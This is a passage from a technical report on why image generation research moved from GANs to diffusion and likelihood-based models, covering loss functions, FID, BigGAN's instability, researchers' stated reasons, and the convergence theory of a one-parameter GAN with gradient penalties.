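# What the shift from GANs to diffusion and likelihood models shows about adversarial training

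## How GANs, diffusion models and likelihood models learn

A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs or sentences, to produce new examples of the same kind. The examples are draws from an unknown probability distribution, p_data, which the model estimates. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, does this with two neural networks. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator's output is used to train the generator. GANs date from 2014, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted data, date from 2015. Between about 2020 and 2022, research on generating images moved from GANs to diffusion models and other likelihood-based models, neither of which needs a discriminator.

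The shift from GANs to diffusion and likelihood models leaves open whether researchers made training against a second learning network reliable or stopped doing it. The answer also matters for language models, because their developers use judges too. A judge is any learned model whose output trains another model, such as a GAN's discriminator or a reward model that learns human preferences. A frozen judge keeps the same parameters while the generator trains against it, whereas a co-trained judge keeps updating on the generator's newest output. Adversarial training, in the GAN sense, means training a generator against a co-trained discriminator. The same term also refers to training a classifier on inputs perturbed to fool it, which is a different practice.

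### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two networks against each other in a game with a single score. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes any sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the data. The score is

V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

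where E_x is an average over real examples and E_z an average over random vectors. Training moves D's parameters to raise V and G's parameters to lower it, hence the name minimax loss. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so V is never above zero, and a value near zero means that the discriminator is right almost every time.

Each round of training updates the discriminator first. The training program draws a small batch of real examples and an equal batch of random vectors, runs the vectors through the generator, and scores both the real and generated examples with D. If one real photograph gets 0.9 and one generated image gets 0.2, the pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. The program then shifts D's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V, leaving G unchanged. The scores might become 0.92 and 0.17. Next, the program draws fresh random vectors, holds D fixed,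 and calculates how the score of each generated image would change with G's parameters. This calculation runs backwards through the discriminator into the generator. A small step in G's parameters then raises the generated images' scores, and the next round starts with a slightly different generator. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, which takes the least computation.

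"Generative Adversarial Nets" also changes the generator's half of the formula for practical use. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D gives them a probability near 0 of being real, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. If D gives an image 0.01, the slope of that term with respect to D's raw output (before it is squashed into the range 0 to 1) is only 0.01 in size, whereas the slope of log D(G(z)) is 0.99. The generator therefore maximises log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same solution and a much larger slope early in training.

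The generator's loss does not include the real data, so the generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, as Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. He compares this to reinforcement learning with a reward function that keeps changing in response to the learner.

### The ideal discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and ask what D should output at some point x. Write a for the density of the data there and b for the density of the generator's samples. The point contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the score, and setting the derivative a/D − b/(1 − D) to zero gives

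D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Where the data density is 0.3 and the generator density is 0.1, the optimal discriminator's output D* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The odds, 0.75 to 0.25, equal the ratio of the two densities. Real samples are three times as common at that point as generated ones, so the generator produces too few samples there. If the generator raises its density there to 0.3, D* drops to 0.5, and if it overshoots to 0.6, D* drops to 0.33.

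When the generator is exactly right, the two densities agree at every point and D* is 1/2 everywhere. No discriminator could do better, since any given image is equally likely to have come from either source. An output of 1/2 everywhere also has no slope, so the generator has no direction in which to move. The score is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest score the generator can reach against an ideal discriminator, and that only the true data distribution reaches it. (The excess over −log 4 is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide.)

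The convergence proof for GANs assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator and that training can adjust the density p_gen directly. Real training meets neither assumption because it makes small updates to the parameters of two networks, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantees do not carry over. The formula for the optimal discriminator, D*, also contains p_gen, so the optimum changes whenever the generator does, which is a source of instability.

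### Next-token likelihood

A likelihood model needs only one network, and the data score it directly. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the model gives the training set the highest probability. For a long object such as a sentence or an image, the chain rule of probability splits the problem into pieces:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

An autoregressive model predicts each piece, or token, from the ones before it. A token may be a fragment of a word, a pixel, or a code for a patch of an image. The loss is the next-token cross-entropy,

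L = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is 2 bits; at 0.5 it is 1 bit. Probabilities over all possible tokens must sum to one, so the model can raise one token's probability only by lowering others. The dataset fixes the correct token at every position before training begins, and the model's predictions don't change it.

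This loss heavily penalizes omissions. If a model assigns a probability of one in a million to something in the data, the loss is about 20 bits each time it appears, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. The drawback is slow generation, because the model produces one token at a time, whereas a GAN produces the whole sample in a single pass. Goodfellow's example is WaveNet, a speech model that in 2016 needed two minutes of computation to generate one second of audio.

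### Diffusion and the denoising loss

Diffusion models break generation into many small denoising steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the training loss that most later versions use or adapt. It starts from a real image x_0 and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, an independent random number for every value in the image:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

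Here t is a step number from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 on a fixed schedule. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, ᾱ_t is 0.64 a little past step 200, so the image has weight 0.8 and the noise has weight 0.6. A pixel value of 0.5 with a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, and the image is no longer recognisable.

The network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the step number and has to output the noise. Its loss is the squared error,

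L_simple = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

If the model predicts −0.7 for the pixel above, the error is 0.3 and the loss is 0.09. The training program can compute this error exactly because it drew the noise itself. Each update uses a random image, a random step and fresh noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works from step 1,000 down to step 1. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise.

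Squared error has a poor reputation for images because a network trained with it predicts the average when many answers are possible. Goodfellow shows a predicted video frame of a turning head in which averaging has practically erased the ears. Diffusion models avoid this problem by removing noise in small steps. When a step removes very little noise, the possible results are close to a single bell curve, and a bell curve of known width is fully described by its average. The variety of the finished images comes from the random draws along the way.

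Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, list a "stationary training objective" among the attractions of diffusion models, and they class these models as likelihood-based. That label needs some explaining, since L_simple contains no likelihood. The exact probability of an image under a diffusion model would require a sum over every noisy path that could lead to it. What one can compute is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the variational bound or evidence lower bound (ELBO). Ho and colleagues showed that, apart from the final step, the terms of this bound that depend on the network reduce to the same squared error on the noise, multiplied by a weight:

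β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t))

In this expression, β_t is the amount of noise that step t adds, α_t is 1 − β_t, and σ_t² is the variance of the new noise in the reverse step. L_simple replaces all these weights with 1. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule and σ_t² equal to β_t, the true bound weights step 2 about 27 times as heavily as step 1,000. L_simple therefore gives relatively less weight to removing faint noise and more to recovering an image from heavy noise.

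Training on L_simple instead of the true bound greatly lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of distance from real images (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the model that Ho and colleagues trained on the true bound had an FID of 13.51, while the one trained on L_simple had an FID of 3.17. The L_simple model was slightly worse at encoding unseen images, needing at most 3.75 bits per colour value, compared with at most 3.70 for the other model.

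*Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) later showed that all the commonly used diffusion losses are weighted sums of ELBOs at different noise levels. If the weight never falls as the noise grows, the loss equals the ELBO for data with Gaussian noise added, which is ordinary training on a likelihood bound plus a form of data augmentation. Flow matching, a popular relative of diffusion, meets this condition in its common form, but noise prediction with the widely used "cosine" schedule does not. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) derives the reweighted losses differently, as weighted sums of bounds tighter than the standard ELBO, and describes practice as converging on weightings that meet the condition.

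Diffusion models can also compete on likelihood when researchers train them for it. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) reports 2.65 bits per value on CIFAR-10 with the unweighted bound, against 2.90 for the Image Transformer, an autoregressive model. So "likelihood-based" is a fair description, though the weighting that gives the best-looking images is often not the one that gives the best likelihood.

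### Mode collapse and non-convergence

Mode collapse is a failure in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the data. A mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one breed in a collection of dog photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of the problem in the original paper: if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it maps many random vectors to the same output. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the image with the highest score. When the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator can move on to another. Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces a toy experiment in which the data form several clusters on a plane, and the generator cycles from one cluster to another without ever covering them all at once.

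Complete collapse is rare in practice, he writes, but partial collapse is common, such as many pictures of the same dog from different angles. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, distinguish strict collapse, where the generator produces only one image, from mode dropping, where it ignores some of the modes. They then use the two terms interchangeably. Both problems arise partly because the generator's loss is an average over its own samples. None of those samples fall in a dropped mode, so the omission adds nothing to the loss directly. The likelihood loss averages over real examples, so examples from any mode the model ignores raise the loss.

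Non-convergence is the broader failure, in which training never settles. Ordinary training reduces a single loss, but in a game between two networks, a step that improves one network's score may undo the other's progress. In the simplest example, one player chooses x to minimize the product xy while the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, but two players who continuously follow their gradients circle that point forever. According to Goodfellow, GANs often oscillate in a similar way, drifting from one kind of sample to another. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues trained an early convolutional GAN eight times on each of four image datasets. With equal learning rates for the two networks, every run on two of the datasets diverged.

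A GAN's loss follows no steady pattern, so researchers cannot tell from it whether training has finished. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez, 2022) calls this the stopping problem. GANs also do not readily supply a likelihood, so researchers need a measure from outside the adversarial training.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual measure for images is FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They ran the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier that had already learned from the ImageNet photo collection. For each image they kept the activations of a late layer, a list of numbers that describes visual features, and ignored the class label. They then computed the mean m and covariance C of these features for the generated images, and m_w and C_w for the real ones:

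FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The standard deviation term can reveal mode collapse, because a generator with the right mean but too little variety still scores badly.

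FID relies on a learned evaluator, Inception-v3, which stays frozen throughout. In ordinary use, generators don't train on its output, so they have no gradient that would teach them to exploit the flaws it misses. FID still creates some selection pressure, because Heusel and colleagues used it to tune learning rates and decide when to stop training, and Dhariwal and Nichol used it to choose their network design.

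FID is also limited because it compares only means and covariances, and two quite different sets of images may agree on both. The score also depends on the choice of reference images. The diffusion model with an FID of 3.17 against its training images has an FID of 5.24 against test images. Dhariwal and Nichol call such metrics an imperfect proxy and also report precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the region of the real data, and recall, the share of real samples that fall within the region of the generated ones. FID does not track likelihood either. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, the autoregressive model Gated PixelCNN encodes test images in fewer bits per value than the diffusion model (3.03 versus 3.75) but has a much worse FID of 65.93.

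### Tamed, escaped, or restricted

In this report, *taming* adversarial training means making it reliable to train a generator against a discriminator that is trained alongside it, and *escaping* it means finding an objective that needs no such discriminator.

To show that adversarial training has become reliable, a generator would have to start from scratch, train against a discriminator that keeps updating, and converge run after run, on new datasets and at larger sizes, without fresh tuning. Its output would also have to cover the data, which can be measured in simple cases. Huang and colleagues use a pretrained classifier to count how many of a dataset's 1,000 equally common modes the generator reproduces. A convergence proof would not be enough. Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that their training rule converges to a local equilibrium under certain assumptions, but they still had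 to find workable learning rates for each experiment. One good FID score would not be enough either, because a team can stop a run at its best point, before training collapses.

A system trained without a discriminator at any stage would support the escape account if it matched or beat GANs on quality and variety, while GANs with comparable data, networks and computation remained fragile. This comparison is necessary because a change in popularity fits either account, since people also leave a working method when another is cheaper or easier to extend. The two accounts could both be true if most of the field moved to other methods and someone later made GANs stable.

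Adversarial training might also survive only in a limited role, after a model has learned most of what it needs by other methods. A diffusion model could learn by denoising and then train briefly against a discriminator, so that it produces an image in one pass instead of hundreds. Two ablations, experiments that remove a component to see what it contributed, would support this reading if the images got worse without the discriminator and the adversarial stage failed without the earlier training. The discriminator would be useful in such a system, but because the generator's output is already close to the data when the adversarial stage begins, this would be weak evidence that the discriminator could have trained the generator from scratch.

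## The historical record: when researchers left GANs and the reasons they gave

### Stabilizing GANs, 2014 to 2018

Goodfellow trained the first GAN in 2014 on small images of handwritten digits. In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), he recalls other students in his Montreal laboratory objecting that training one neural network was hard enough without training a second one in its inner loop. He tried it anyway, with settings copied from an earlier classifier, and the first run worked. He attributes this to luck, since researchers often have to try dozens of combinations of settings to get a new network to work. About a year later, LAPGAN produced sharper images, building each one up through several resolutions. In November 2015, DCGAN, a convolutional design, drew many more researchers and artists to GANs.

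Much of the work over the next three years went into keeping training stable. Some researchers changed the loss, as in the Wasserstein GAN of 2017, which lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability. Others constrained the discriminator. Gradient penalties discourage steep slopes in its output, and spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch an input. Iglesias and colleagues review 21 variants that change the architecture and 12 that change the loss. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) described GAN training without such aids as "notoriously brittle".

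Scores still improved quickly. On ImageNet photographs at 128×128 pixels, a GAN with spectral normalization (SN-GAN) had an FID of 27.62, and SA-GAN, which added attention layers, had 18.65. BigGAN (Brock et al., 2018) reached 8.7, and a deeper version reached 5.7.

### BigGAN on ImageNet and JFT-300M

BigGAN's gains came mostly from size. With SA-GAN's settings, including batches of 256 images, the model trained for a million iterations without collapsing. When Brock and colleagues raised the batch to 2,048 images, FID fell from 18.65 to 12.39, but training collapsed after 732,000 iterations. Widening both networks by half lowered FID to 9.54, and training collapsed at about 295,000 iterations. With all the changes, FID was 8.51 and the collapse came at about 165,000. During a collapse, image quality dropped from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations, so the team saved copies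 of the model during training and took its scores from the last good one.

Brock and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse. Limiting the generator's weights never worked. An R1 gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's slope small on real images, did prevent collapse, but it lowered the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can confidently assign the images to a class. The score fell by 45% at the recommended penalty strength and by 20% at the lowest strength that still ruled out sudden collapse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a similar effect. Training with the Wasserstein loss, one of the earlier remedies, did not stay stable for more than a few thousand iterations. They concluded that the best results came from allowing collapse late in training and stopping before it happened. Because they could not get both stability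 and state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, they had not tamed GAN training by the standard of reliability set out earlier.

In a less often cited result from the same paper, Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a Google dataset more than two hundred times the size of ImageNet. They kept the same training and regularization methods, and the models "remain stable over many hundreds of thousands of iterations". The researchers concluded only that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the instability.

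One possible reason is memorization, which is harder with a larger dataset. On ImageNet, the discriminator classified over 98% of its training images correctly but only 50–55% of unseen ones, which is close to chance. A discriminator that has memorized the real images gets almost no signal from them, and Brock and colleagues suspected that this made training unstable.

The same number of iterations also makes far fewer passes through JFT than through ImageNet. With one batch of 2,048 per iteration, a pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images takes about 630 iterations, so the collapse at 165,000 came after some 260 passes. A pass through the JFT images takes about 143,000 iterations, so a run of 500,000 would use each image three or four times. The JFT result therefore shows that a large GAN can train for a long time on fresh data. It doesn't show whether the same GAN could train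 for hundreds of passes without collapsing, though with that much data so many passes may never be needed.

On JFT, the best model still scored far worse than held-out real images, with an FID of 13.75 against 1.94. These scores use a classifier trained on JFT, so they aren't comparable with the ImageNet ones. Encouragingly, widening the networks from 96 to 128 base channels cut FID from 18.84 to 13.75, whereas the extra width had not helped on ImageNet.

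### Diffusion models overtake GANs, 2020 to 2022

The 2020 diffusion model by Ho and colleagues did very well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but GANs were still ahead on larger images. When Dhariwal and Nichol rescored both kinds of model with the same code, the 2020 diffusion model had an FID of 4.89 on 256×256 bedrooms, against 2.35 for StyleGAN, a leading GAN for single-category images. On cats its FID was 17.1, against 7.25 for StyleGAN2. Dhariwal and Nichol's own improved diffusion model, published earlier in 2021, scored 12.26 on ImageNet at 256×256, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep.

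Their next model closed the gap. The table gives its ImageNet FIDs, with recall, the measure of coverage, in brackets.

| Image size | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion, no guidance | Diffusion with classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 6.02 (0.35) | 5.91 (0.65) | 2.97 (0.59) |
| 256×256 | 6.95 (0.28) | 10.94 (0.63) | 4.59 (0.52) |
| 512×512 | 8.43 (0.29) | 23.24 (0.60) | 7.72 (0.42) |

Without guidance, the diffusion model barely beat BigGAN-deep at the smallest size and lost clearly at the other two. Classifier guidance made the difference. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognise the class y of a noisy image x_t, then held it fixed and used its gradient to steer each denoising step. If the diffusion model would draw the next image from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, guidance moves the mean to

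μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and s sets the strength. A strength of s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier finds one image twice as likely as another to be a corgi, s = 1 favours it by a factor of 2, and s = 10 by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. Strong guidance thus gives up variety for images that clearly belong to their class. At 256×256, going from s = 1 to s = 10 raised precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and cut recall from 0.52 to 0.32.

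The diffusion model that beat BigGAN at the larger sizes therefore also used a second network, a classifier. But the classifier was not used to train the generator, and it didn't have to be updated as the generator changed.

The guided model's narrow win at 512×512 also depends on how FID is computed. Brock and colleagues had reported 7.5 for BigGAN-deep at that size, which would have beaten the guided model's 7.72. Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed the scores because small differences in implementation affect them. Their best system, which generates a small guided image and enlarges it with a second diffusion model, reached 3.85, clearly better than either score for BigGAN-deep.

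Image generators became widely known in 2022 through systems that turn written descriptions into pictures. DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion used diffusion, while Parti predicted image tokens one after another. That October, Irpan (2022) observed that the advances in image generation had come from a different paradigm, not a better GAN. Goodfellow says GANs played little part in the text-prompt era, though adversarial training survives as a component of many image generators. In July 2025, *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025) called diffusion and flow matching the "workhorses" of generative AI.

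### The reasons researchers gave

Dhariwal and Nichol gave their reasons for choosing diffusion models over GANs in 2021, when GANs still held the best scores on most image tasks. They wrote that GANs capture less of the variety in the data than likelihood-based models do. GANs are also often difficult to train and collapse without carefully chosen settings, which makes them hard to scale and apply to new domains. They wrote that diffusion models cover the data distribution, scale easily and have a stationary objective, meaning a loss whose target stays the same throughout training.

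Dhariwal and Nichol test only the first of these reasons. BigGAN-deep's recall on ImageNet is about half that of the unguided diffusion model at every image size in the table. They cite earlier work, including the BigGAN paper, on the difficulty of training GANs. Their own experiments compare finished models and do not count how many training runs of each kind fail. No BigGAN-deep model was available at 64×64 pixels, so they trained one themselves, and it reached an FID of 4.06, compared with 2.07 for their best diffusion model. None of their experiments isolates the effect of the stationary objective.

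Goodfellow's 2025 explanation returns to the objection from 2014. He told Bauman that the difficulty of training a second network in the inner loop is "a lot of why" GANs are no longer the state of the art. He said GANs worked well enough to get image generation started, but methods without that added complexity later overtook them. In 2014, he added, nobody knew of a great alternative. As the inventor of GANs, he has no obvious motive to talk them down, but he is looking back a decade later and offers a judgement without new measurements. His account is also milder than a claim that GANs cannot work, since a method can lose because it takes more effort for the same result.

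The computer scientist Tom Goldstein made a stronger claim, which Gwern quotes in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. He said that GAN training has to solve a saddle-point problem, which is "quite unstable", and that simple tricks help without removing the difficulty. At a saddle point, the score is at its lowest in the generator's direction and at its highest in the discriminator's, like the middle of a mountain pass. The xy game described earlier has its solution at such a point, which the two players circle without reaching. Goldstein notes that stable methods for ImageNet took three years to appear after 2014, and he expected training to be "extremely challenging" on a dataset as large and diverse as the one behind DALL·E, OpenAI's 2021 text-to-image model.

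Ochs shows in *Why Adversarial Diffusion Trains More Stably Than GANs* that adversarial training produces such circling near an optimum and that diffusion's squared-error loss does not. In small two-dimensional experiments, a diffusion model trained adversarially tolerated a wider range of learning rates than a GAN. Diffusion's stability may therefore come partly from dividing the task into small steps, and not only from the absence of an opponent. However, BigGAN's stable training on 292 million JFT images goes against Goldstein's forecast for very large datasets.

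### Gwern's case that researchers abandoned GANs

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argues that GANs were never shown to fail at scale. In his account, the few people who were scaling them up moved to other problems or ran into trivial obstacles, and those who later had the means to do so happened to specialise in other kinds of model.

His main evidence is the JFT-300M run. He points out that researchers who cite the BigGAN paper to show that GANs are unstable leave out its finding that the instability went away on this larger dataset. He takes this to mean that GANs are unstable because people train small models on small datasets. He adds that it would be odd if GANs were unstable at a million images, stable at a hundred million and unstable again at a billion.

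Gwern gets the paper's facts right but draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does, which says only that larger datasets might partly help. "Scale" also covers several changes that had opposite effects in the paper's experiments. Larger batches and wider networks made training on ImageNet less stable, and it began to collapse under settings that had worked at small scale, while more data made training more stable. A GAN the size of the 2022 systems would have had much larger batches, a much wider network and much more data, and no experiment from the period shows whether its training would have been more or less stable overall.

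Gwern's second piece of evidence comes from Tensorfork, an informal group he belonged to, which trained GANs on donated computing time. In 2020 the group pooled ImageNet, anime pictures, portraits and a large collection of Flickr photographs into a set of about 110 million images. It trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on the whole set without labels, in what it called "chaos runs", rather than following the conventional advice to train a separate model on each collection. Neither model became unstable.

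The images were poor, however. StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", which Gwern blames on the heavy regularization that keeps it stable. BigGAN was still improving but far from finished when the runs ended. Its code also had a bug, which the group found only after disbanding, that initialised a scaling parameter to 0, unlike the original model. Stability is easier to achieve when the generator learns little, as Brock and colleagues found when they strengthened their penalties, and the StyleGAN2 run seems to be another example. The BigGAN run is better evidence of stability because its images were still improving, but Gwern gives no scores or run lengths for it.

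Gwern asked researchers, and readers on Reddit and Twitter, for examples of large GAN runs, published or not, that had diverged or otherwise failed, and received none. He also asked Andrew Brock whether problems with BigGAN explained the lack of follow-up work. Brock said they did not and that his interest had shifted to more basic questions of network design.

Brock's answer is direct testimony about one career, and it weakens the idea that the leading GAN team gave up in defeat. The lack of reported failures is weaker evidence. Failed runs are seldom published, and if almost nobody trained GANs at that scale, there would be few failures to report. A later team did report a difficulty of this kind. According to Weights & Biases' *Outperforming Diffusion Models with GigaGAN*, the developers of the text-to-image model GigaGAN first tried StyleGAN2 and found that it did not scale to millions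 of varied objects and scenes. They then built a GAN that did, which fits Gwern's prediction better than Goldstein's.

### Other explanations for the shift

Extra training computation does not seem to explain why diffusion models beat GANs in 2021. At 256×256, the guided model in the table did use more, taking 962 days on a V100, a graphics processor common at the time, against an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But Dhariwal and Nichol also report shorter runs. At 128×128, a guided model trained for 63 V100-days had an FID of 5.67, against 6.02 for BigGAN-deep at 64 to 128 days. A two-stage model at 256×256 reached 4.93 with 126 days. The BigGAN training times are rough conversions from a different kind of chip, and the figures leave out the computation either side used to find good settings. Later studies matched the two approaches more closely. The diffusion model in the table does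 need more computation to generate images, with 250 passes for each image where a GAN needs one.

Architecture is harder to rule out. BigGAN dated from 2018, and Dhariwal and Nichol had three more years of network design to draw on. They suspected that diffusion lagged partly because researchers had refined GAN architectures much more thoroughly. In their tests at 128×128, architectural changes including more attention layers and a building block from BigGAN lowered the diffusion model's FID by 3.00, from 13.21. The unguided model's lead over BigGAN-deep at that size was only 0.11, so with the same loss and the same stable training but without the better architecture, diffusion would probably have lost that comparison. Nobody made similar improvements to the GAN's architecture. LOGAN, a 2019 GAN that adjusts the random input vector during training, had already reached 3.36 at 128×128, ahead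 of the unguided diffusion model but behind the guided one.

Text conditioning affected the comparison between GANs and diffusion models more in 2022 than in 2021. A label or caption tells the generator which part of the distribution to produce, which makes the task easier. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model improved from 26.21 on ImageNet without class labels to 10.94 with them. GANs depended on labels as well. Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues note in *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels* (2019) that few methods besides BigGAN had scaled GANs to ImageNet, and that most of those used class labels. The 2021 comparison was fair in this respect, since both models received the class. A year later, the public was comparing diffusion models that followed written prompts with older GANs that mostly could not. Gwern attributes this to timing, since most GANs predate the text encoders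 that made prompts practical, and he sees no reason why a GAN could not use them.

Sample diversity is the best-supported of the stated reasons, but the gap between GANs and diffusion models varies with the data. On bedrooms, recall was 0.48 for StyleGAN and 0.51 for the diffusion model. On cats, it was 0.43 for StyleGAN2 and 0.52 for the diffusion model. The gap is large on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Gwern accepts that GANs favour quality over coverage and argues that most users would want that anyway. Classifier guidance partly supports his argument, since it deliberately gives up recall for cleaner images, but users of a diffusion model can choose how much to give up. BigGAN users can also trade variety for quality, by drawing the random vector from a narrower range. Even at the full range, though, BigGAN-deep's recall at 256×256 was 0.28, below the diffusion model's 0.32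 at the strongest guidance tested.

Researchers could have left GANs because of cost and fashion, even if the method had no faults. VITAlab (2018), a research group that publishes notes on new papers, expected BigGAN to be extremely hard to reproduce because it used 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips and the JFT images. Few groups could have followed it up. Diffusion also appealed because it was new. In 2022, Irpan placed image generation about a third of the way up its development curve, partly because the field had just changed paradigm. A researcher who expects large, easy gains from a young method has reason to switch even if the older one still works.

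Researchers also did not choose independently. Once a few well-equipped laboratories had released strong diffusion models, everyone else could build on their code and tested settings, which made diffusion the easier choice. Later adoptions therefore add very little to the evidence from the first few. Researchers also partly inherited the reasons they gave in their papers' introductions. Gwern notes that the works Dhariwal and Nichol cite for GAN instability date from 2016 and 2018, and the experiments in those works used much smaller datasets than the ones in use by 2022.

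The record of researchers' choices can show that an alternative to GANs existed and was good enough for capable researchers to prefer it. By 2021 a generator trained without a discriminator had matched or beaten the leading GANs on ImageNet, which supports the escape account. The record is much weaker evidence about how GANs would have done with the same investment. Testing this at the time would have required training a GAN on hundreds of millions of captioned images, with an up-to-date architecture and the computing budget of a 2022 text-to-image system, and repeating the run several times to see how often it collapsed. Gwern looked for large GAN runs of any kind and found only BigGAN's and Tensorfork's.

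## Theory: why a co-trained judge is harder to train against than a fixed target

Goldstein and Gwern disagree about whether GANs are inherently unstable. Theory cannot predict how a GAN the size of a 2022 text-to-image system would have behaved, but it does identify two separate problems. First, the generator's target moves, because the discriminator changes whenever the generator does. Second, when real and generated data barely overlap, a discriminator that separates them almost perfectly gives the generator no useful gradient.

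### The one-parameter GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the moving target using a GAN with one parameter per network. Every real example is 0, and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator's raw output, before it is squashed into the range 0 to 1, is D(x) = ψx. The only equilibrium, where neither network can improve its own score by changing only its own parameter, is θ = 0 and ψ = 0. There, the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same output.

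With the minimax loss, the score is

V = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(ψθ))

The gradients for θ and ψ both contain the factor e^(ψθ)/(1 + e^(ψθ)), which equals 1/2 at the equilibrium. Fixing it at 1/2 linearizes the problem, which is accurate as long as both parameters stay small. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step is then

θ_new = θ + 0.05·ψ

ψ_new = ψ − 0.05·θ

(Mescheder and colleagues give D the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the results.)

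Suppose the generator starts at θ = 0.1, to the right of the data at 0, and the discriminator starts flat. After one step the discriminator's slope is −0.005, so numbers further left get higher scores. The generator starts moving left, but slowly, and after two steps it is at 0.09975. The slope keeps getting steeper as long as θ is positive, and is about −0.104 when the generator reaches 0 after about 31 steps. This slope pushes the generator past the data. The generator keeps moving left until the discriminator reverses its slope, then overshoots the data again on the way back. After about 126 steps the pair has completed one cycle, and the generator is back on the right at about 0.117, further from the data than it began.

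Squaring and adding the two update rules gives the rate of growth:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + 0.05²)·(θ² + ψ²)

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √1.0025, or about 0.125%, at each step, and by a factor of about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. The exact figures depend on the linearization, but Mescheder and colleagues proved that even without it, the distance increases at every step for any starting point and learning rate.

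However, this growth occurs only when both networks update simultaneously. GAN training usually alternates between them, and in the linearized example alternating updates move the pair in a closed loop around the solution, so it neither converges nor diverges. Mescheder and colleagues also saw such stable cycles in their simulations. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to maximize log D. With this loss and infinitely small steps, the pair spirals towards the solution, but so slowly that getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as long.

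The circling persists because the loss does not flatten the discriminator once the generator is right. At θ = 0 the product ψθ is zero whatever the slope, so a steep discriminator has the same loss as a flat one. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with images if realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply away from that surface without changing its output for any image on it, and the slope then pushes a correct generator off the surface.

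### The R1 and R2 gradient penalties

A gradient penalty gives the discriminator a reason to become flat. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple versions:

R1 = (γ/2) · E_real[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) · E_generated[‖∇D(x)‖²]

Here ∇D(x) measures how quickly the raw output changes as the example x changes, and γ sets the penalty's strength. R1 averages the squared slope over real examples, and R2 averages it over generated ones. Training subtracts the penalty from the score the discriminator maximizes.

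In the one-parameter GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 are both equal to (γ/2)ψ². With γ = 0.5, the generator's update stays the same and the discriminator's becomes

ψ_new = 0.95·ψ − 0.05·θ

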